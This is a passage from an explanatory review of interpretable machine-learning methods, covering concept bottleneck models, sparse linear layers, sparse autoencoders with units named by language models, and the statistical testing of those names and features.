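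Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected the prediction of each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that all the concepts had similar maps in chest X-ray models trained on data where every image in a class had the same concept labels. Saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that they may be unsuited to this task, but the maps still give reason to doubt that a network detects "leg colour" from the legs.

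The unreadable step also seems to cause most of the errors in the knee models. The classifier of Margeloiu and colleagues had an error of 0.16 when given the true values of all ten concepts, and 0.42 to 0.44 when a network predicted them. The 0.16 is low partly because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. For this task, then, the readable step mostly restates a medical definition, and the difficult part is detecting the bone spurs and narrow joints.

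## Features found or written by neural networks

Koh and colleagues' concept models required people to choose every concept and label it in the training images. Researchers have tried to avoid this work by getting the features from neural networks. They can search inside a trained network for useful features and name them afterwards, or ask a language model to write the features as questions and answer them for each text.

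### Sparse layers on deep features

The last step of most image classifiers is a linear model. ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called deep features, and computes a weighted sum of them for each class. With 1,000 classes, that step has about two million coefficients. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the deep features but refitted the coefficients with the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class.

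The table shows how accurate the ordinary and sparse layers were with all their features and with only those with the largest coefficients.

| Task | Ordinary layer, all features | Ordinary layer, strongest only | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (10 strongest) | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (5 strongest) | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

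The ordinary review classifier barely beats guessing when it uses only its five strongest features, so listing those features would not explain how the whole model performs. With the sparse layer, the five strongest features give the same accuracy as the whole model.

The deep features still had no names, so Wong and colleagues showed people what activates them. For images, they generated pictures that give the feature a high value. For text, they used LIME to collect the words that matter most to it. In one experiment, online workers saw such pictures for five features that a model uses to recognise an undisclosed class. They guessed which of three photographs best matched the class according to the model. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Random choice would give 33%.

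Developers can use such a layer to find faults. One language model for flagging toxic comments had treated words about religion, nationality and sexuality as signs of toxicity, so its developers retrained it to stop this. The word lists from a sparse layer suggested that the retrained model now treated the same words as evidence against toxicity. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments. This changed the retrained model's prediction to "not toxic" for 74% of them with the sparse layer and 62% with the ordinary layer. The fault was therefore also present with the ordinary layer, where the developers would have had trouble seeing it.

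A sparse layer also makes some errors easy to trace. More than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes disappeared when the researchers set a single feature to zero. A developer looking for faults can work with a generated picture or a list of words, but a patient who wants a reason needs a feature she can put into words.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many entries of an embedding respond to several unrelated things, so no short name fits them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few units from a large set. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that a large collection of texts may contain thousands of concepts, but a single sentence contains very few.

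1. **Encode.** The autoencoder computes a score for each unit, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant.
2. **Keep a few units.** It keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. Any negative scores also become zero. The remaining scores are the units' activations.
3. **Reconstruct.** Each unit has its own list of numbers, as long as the embedding. The autoencoder multiplies each list by the unit's activation and adds up the results.
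4. **Learn.** Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original embedding.

Some versions replace the second step with an L1 penalty on the activations. Here is a made-up example with a two-number embedding of a doctor's note, three units and K set to 1:

```
embedding:         (1.5, 1.3)

unit A (0.8, 0.6)    score = 0.8*1.5 + 0.6*1.3 =  1.98
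unit B (0.6, -0.8)   score = 0.6*1.5 - 0.8*1.3 = -0.14
unit C (0, 1)        score = 0*1.5   + 1*1.3   =  1.30

keep the highest:  A = 1.98, B = 0, C = 0
reconstruction:    1.98 * (0.8, 0.6) = (1.58, 1.19)
squared error:     0.02
```

For simplicity, each unit in this example uses the same numbers for encoding and reconstruction, although real autoencoders can learn them separately. If notes about chest pain tend to have embeddings in the direction of (0.8, 0.6), unit A will be active for those notes, even though neither entry of the embedding stands for chest pain. This doesn't require labeled notes. However, training only optimizes reconstruction, so a unit may not match an idea people have a word for.

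### Naming the units and choosing a few

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method for finding named features that predict an outcome.

1. They compute an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each text and train an autoencoder with about a thousand units on the embeddings.
2. They fit a regression with an L1 penalty to the activations and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 units remain.
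3. They show a language model, GPT-4o, ten texts that activate a unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes the first group. They do this three times for each unit. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then applies each suggested name to 200 texts, and they keep the name that best predicts which texts activate the unit strongly.

Movva and colleagues test the 20 names on a held-out set of texts. GPT-4o-mini labels whether each name applies to each text, and a second regression predicts the outcome from these yes/no labels. They call a name significant if its coefficient in this regression passes a test at the 0.25% level, which is the usual 5% divided by 20 to account for testing 20 names (the Bonferroni correction).

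| Texts | Outcome | Training texts | Significant names | Fit with all 20 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of headlines for the same article | Which got more clicks | 8,800 | 15 | AUC 0.69 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating from 1 to 5 | 200,000 | 15 | 76% of the variance |
| Speeches in the US Congress | Party of the speaker | 114,000 | 15 | AUC 0.70 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. The names can also be more informative than single words or phrases. An earlier study of the speeches found that the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the companies. The new method produced the feature "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". When Movva and colleagues added 33 significant names to the 300 phrases from that study,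 the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.74.

A developer can build the final model on the activations or on the answers. The name of an activation is a description that someone attached afterwards, and it may be wrong. When the model uses the answers instead, the name defines the feature, so "the headline asks the reader a question" is a true reason whenever the answer is right.

Movva and colleagues prove that a predictive unit with an accurate name gives a predictive answer. They measure prediction by separation, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature. For outcomes between 0 and 1:

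```
separation of the name  >=  separation of the unit
                            - (1 - the lower of precision and recall)
                              / share of texts without the feature
```

The last share is the lower of two figures, one for the unit and one for the name. If the unit is active in 10% of texts, the name applies to 10%, and precision and recall are both 90%, the name's separation is lower than the unit's by at most 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. A name is therefore guaranteed a separation of at least 0.19 if its unit has 0.30, but none if its unit has 0.11. All but one of the significant headline names had a separation of 0.16 or less, so developers can't rely on the guarantee and have to test the names on new texts.

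Selecting units by how well they predict can also favour ones that merely reflect something else, such as a speech's topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the second step to account for other variables the researcher specifies.

### Whether the units improve predictions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether units resembling human concepts make better inputs for a classifier. The tests covered 113 yes/no problems, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, directly used the numbers by which a language model, Gemma-2-9B, represents the end of each text. The alternative was logistic regression with an L1 penalty on up to 16 or 128 autoencoder units.

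The researchers simulated a developer who tries several methods and uses the one that does best on validation data. When they added the autoencoder models to the five ordinary methods, the developer chose an autoencoder model for 14 of the 113 problems, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The units didn't help when training cases were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression on the original numbers when the test data differed from the training data, for example because the researchers had translated it.

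An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder units. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by using each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, which raised the autoencoder models' win rate on 60 problems from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the win rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak comparison.

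Peng and colleagues, whose two lead authors also developed the naming method above, point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original. They argue that the negative results concern tasks in which the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting happy tweets, whereas autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. Both sets of results fit this view, because Movva and colleagues compared their method with other ways of finding named features rather than with the best classifier. The reason to use the units in a readable model must therefore be their names, since the units don't make the predictions better.

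Ordinary classifiers can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. One unit distinguished AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed this through the unit, then found that the ordinary logistic regression also responded most to punctuation when they ran it on other texts.

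### Letting a language model write the features

A developer can also start with the names. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from doctors' notes which patients will return within a month. A language model reads some notes with their outcomes and proposes questions, such as "does the note mention chest pain?" It then answers each question for every note, which gives a table of yes/no features. Any of the models in the earlier sections can use this table:

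```
IF mentions chest pain AND mentions missed medication   THEN predict return
ELSE IF lives alone AND mentions a fall                 THEN predict return
ELSE                                                    predict no return
```

HypoGeniC, an existing method of this kind, scores the proposed features on labelled texts and uses the texts it gets wrong to propose new ones. Movva and colleagues ran it on their three datasets, using 20 features for each dataset.

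| | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Significant names, of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, then names | AUC 0.69 | 76% of variance | AUC 0.70 | 45 | $1.29 |
| Features proposed by a language model | AUC 0.65 | 78% of variance | AUC 0.68 | 20 | $11.02 |

The predictions were about equally good, but the autoencoder gave more than twice as many significant names. HypoGeniC was more expensive because it needs answers for the training texts while it is still choosing features. In this comparison, it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to propose features, so it might do better with a stronger one.

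Features can predict well without being useful, as the restaurant reviews show. One of HypoGeniC's most predictive features, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates the star rating, so a restaurant owner would learn little from it. The autoencoder's feature names mentioned food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices, which the owner could act on.

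The answers may also be wrong, and error rates for the answers alone are hard to find. Movva and colleagues provide indirect evidence from encyclopedia articles and congressional bills whose topics people had labelled. They defined an outcome by a few of these topics and checked whether each method could recover the topics. Answers based on the autoencoder's names matched the human labels with an average F1 of 0.47 to 0.67, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for HypoGeniC's features. A low F1 can come from the wrong question or from wrong answers to the right one.

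Even a low error rate can matter for a rare feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes mention chest pain, and the language model gives the wrong answer for 5% of the notes that mention it and 5% of those that don't. It correctly answers yes for 95 of the 100 notes but also answers yes for 45 of the other 900, so about a third of its yes answers are wrong. If 30% of patients with chest pain return and 5% of the others do, the correct coefficient for chest pain is 2.1. A logistic regression trained on the language model's answers would get about 1.6, because the "yes" group includes patients without chest pain, who return less often. A hospital can estimate the error rate by having doctors answer the same questions for a sample of notes. A patient can also find an error in her own case by reading the note, but she couldn't find an error in a unit's activation that way.

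*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) uses language models as the classifier too. One model writes classification rules in ordinary language, and a second applies them to each case. The first model then uses examples of the errors to revise the rules until they stop improving on validation data. Baker tested this on tables instead of free text and disguised the three real datasets, for example by presenting Titanic passengers as medical patients, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the data. Each prediction combined the votes of three sets of rules. The method was more accurate than logistic regression, CORELS and the other readable methods on five of six datasets, with accuracy ranging from 75% to 89% on those five.

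However, the comparison is doubtful, because a baseline that is supposed to predict the more common class for everyone gets only 23% to 46% accuracy on five of the datasets, even though these are yes/no problems. The rules are also less exact than a rule list, because nobody can follow how the second model interprets them. If the rules are precise enough, the developer can avoid this problem by running them in an ordinary program instead of the second model.

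### Testing a name

A unit's name is a hypothesis about what activates it. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes a common way to test such a hypothesis. A language model proposes a name based on texts that activate the unit and texts that don't, then uses only the name to predict which new texts activate it.

Such tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which can make a name seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 10,000 texts, and its name applies to 90% of the active texts and 5% of the inactive ones.

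| Test | Active texts the name fits | Inactive texts the name fits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active and 100 inactive texts | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| All 10,000 texts | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Someone who read the name as a description of the unit would be wrong about most of the texts it fits.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that some units had names that were wrong or too broad. One unit identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, named for mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it responded to the English phrase "living room" but not to the French equivalent. A model that used this unit would fail on French texts, and the unit's name would not show why.

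*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why searching for a unit that detects a given concept and naming what a given unit detects can give different answers. In its example, one unit is active for every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. A search for "tiger" would find this unit, but an accurate name for it would be "tiger or car". Requiring several units to be active at once can exclude the cars, much as a rule becomes more specific when it joins tests with "and". The paper also proves that some concepts can't be separated in this way, however many units the developer combines.

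*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoder units with attributes that people have labelled in images. An attribute may be spread over several units. For "striped belly", one unit might respond to stripes and another to the belly. The method therefore picks the best-matching unit, sets aside the images it covers and looks for another unit to cover the rest, as CN2 does with rules. An autoencoder with more units is more likely to match an attribute by chance, so the method subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

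A unit that responds to trees can be matched to the attribute "striped belly" if striped birds usually sit in trees. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid belly in one and a striped belly in the other. If the units matched to "striped belly" switch on in 60 of 100 pairs when the stripes appear and switch off in 5, the average response is (60 − 5)/100 = 0.55, whereas units that respond only to trees would score zero.

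Autoencoders with more units matched the human labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these edits. Moderate sizes gave the best compromise. A developer who chose the autoencoder that best matched the labels could therefore get less trustworthy names. Of the study's measures, only the matching scores and the edits reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

Wong and colleagues had edited images to test descriptions written by people. Online workers described one deep feature behind the class "ballplayer" as a chain-link fence. When the researchers added such a fence to photographs of other things, the sparse model predicted "ballplayer". This result supports the description and also shows that the model predicts "ballplayer" for a bad reason.

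In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder together with a small classifier that copies a language model's decisions. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how often the decision changed. They also report this rate for only the texts that activate the unit, because the average over all texts can hide an important unit. If a unit is active in 1% of texts and setting it to zero changes half of those decisions, the overall rate is only 0.5%.

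They checked whether each unit has a consistent meaning by using a separate language model to measure how similar the sentences that activate it are. Compared with four other methods, theirs found the most coherent units but ranked second in how much the units affected decisions. Neither measure tests whether a unit's label is correct, so an influential and coherent unit can still be mislabeled.

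### Chance findings among thousands of units

With thousands of units, some will seem to predict any outcome by chance. Movva and colleagues guard against this with held-out texts and the Bonferroni correction, and a quarter of their 60 names failed the test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate hypotheses on a large scale should also test them on that scale. It uses an autoencoder trained on an outside collection of texts, so the units don't depend on the data under study.

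Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to 512 units and 4,096 film-review sentences. It creates an artificial copy of each unit that has the same correlations with the other units but no connection to the outcome. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty then chooses between the originals and the copies:

```
W = |coefficient of the unit| - |coefficient of its copy|
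```

A useless unit is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of units that lose by a wide margin is roughly the number of useless units that win by the same margin. Enkhbayar set the cut-off so that, on average, at most 10% of the selected units would be false discoveries, and 129 units passed.

He concludes that the other 75% carry noise or spurious correlations, but a unit can also fail the test because its effect is weak or another unit carries the same information. The guarantee depends on how well the artificial copies imitate the units. He generated the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, but the activations of a sparse autoencoder are mostly zero. The experiment covers only one small language model. Passing the test shows only that a unit is related to the outcome, so its name still has to be tested separately.

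Readable names can help researchers spot a bad selection. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses units to correct for differences between groups of texts that could distort an estimated effect. In simulations where the researchers made religion the source of the distortion, the units selected most often included one named for explicit references to Bible scripture. If the names had been unrelated to religion, the researchers would have known that something was wrong. With real data, nobody knows the true source, so this check depends on an expert who can tell which names are plausible.
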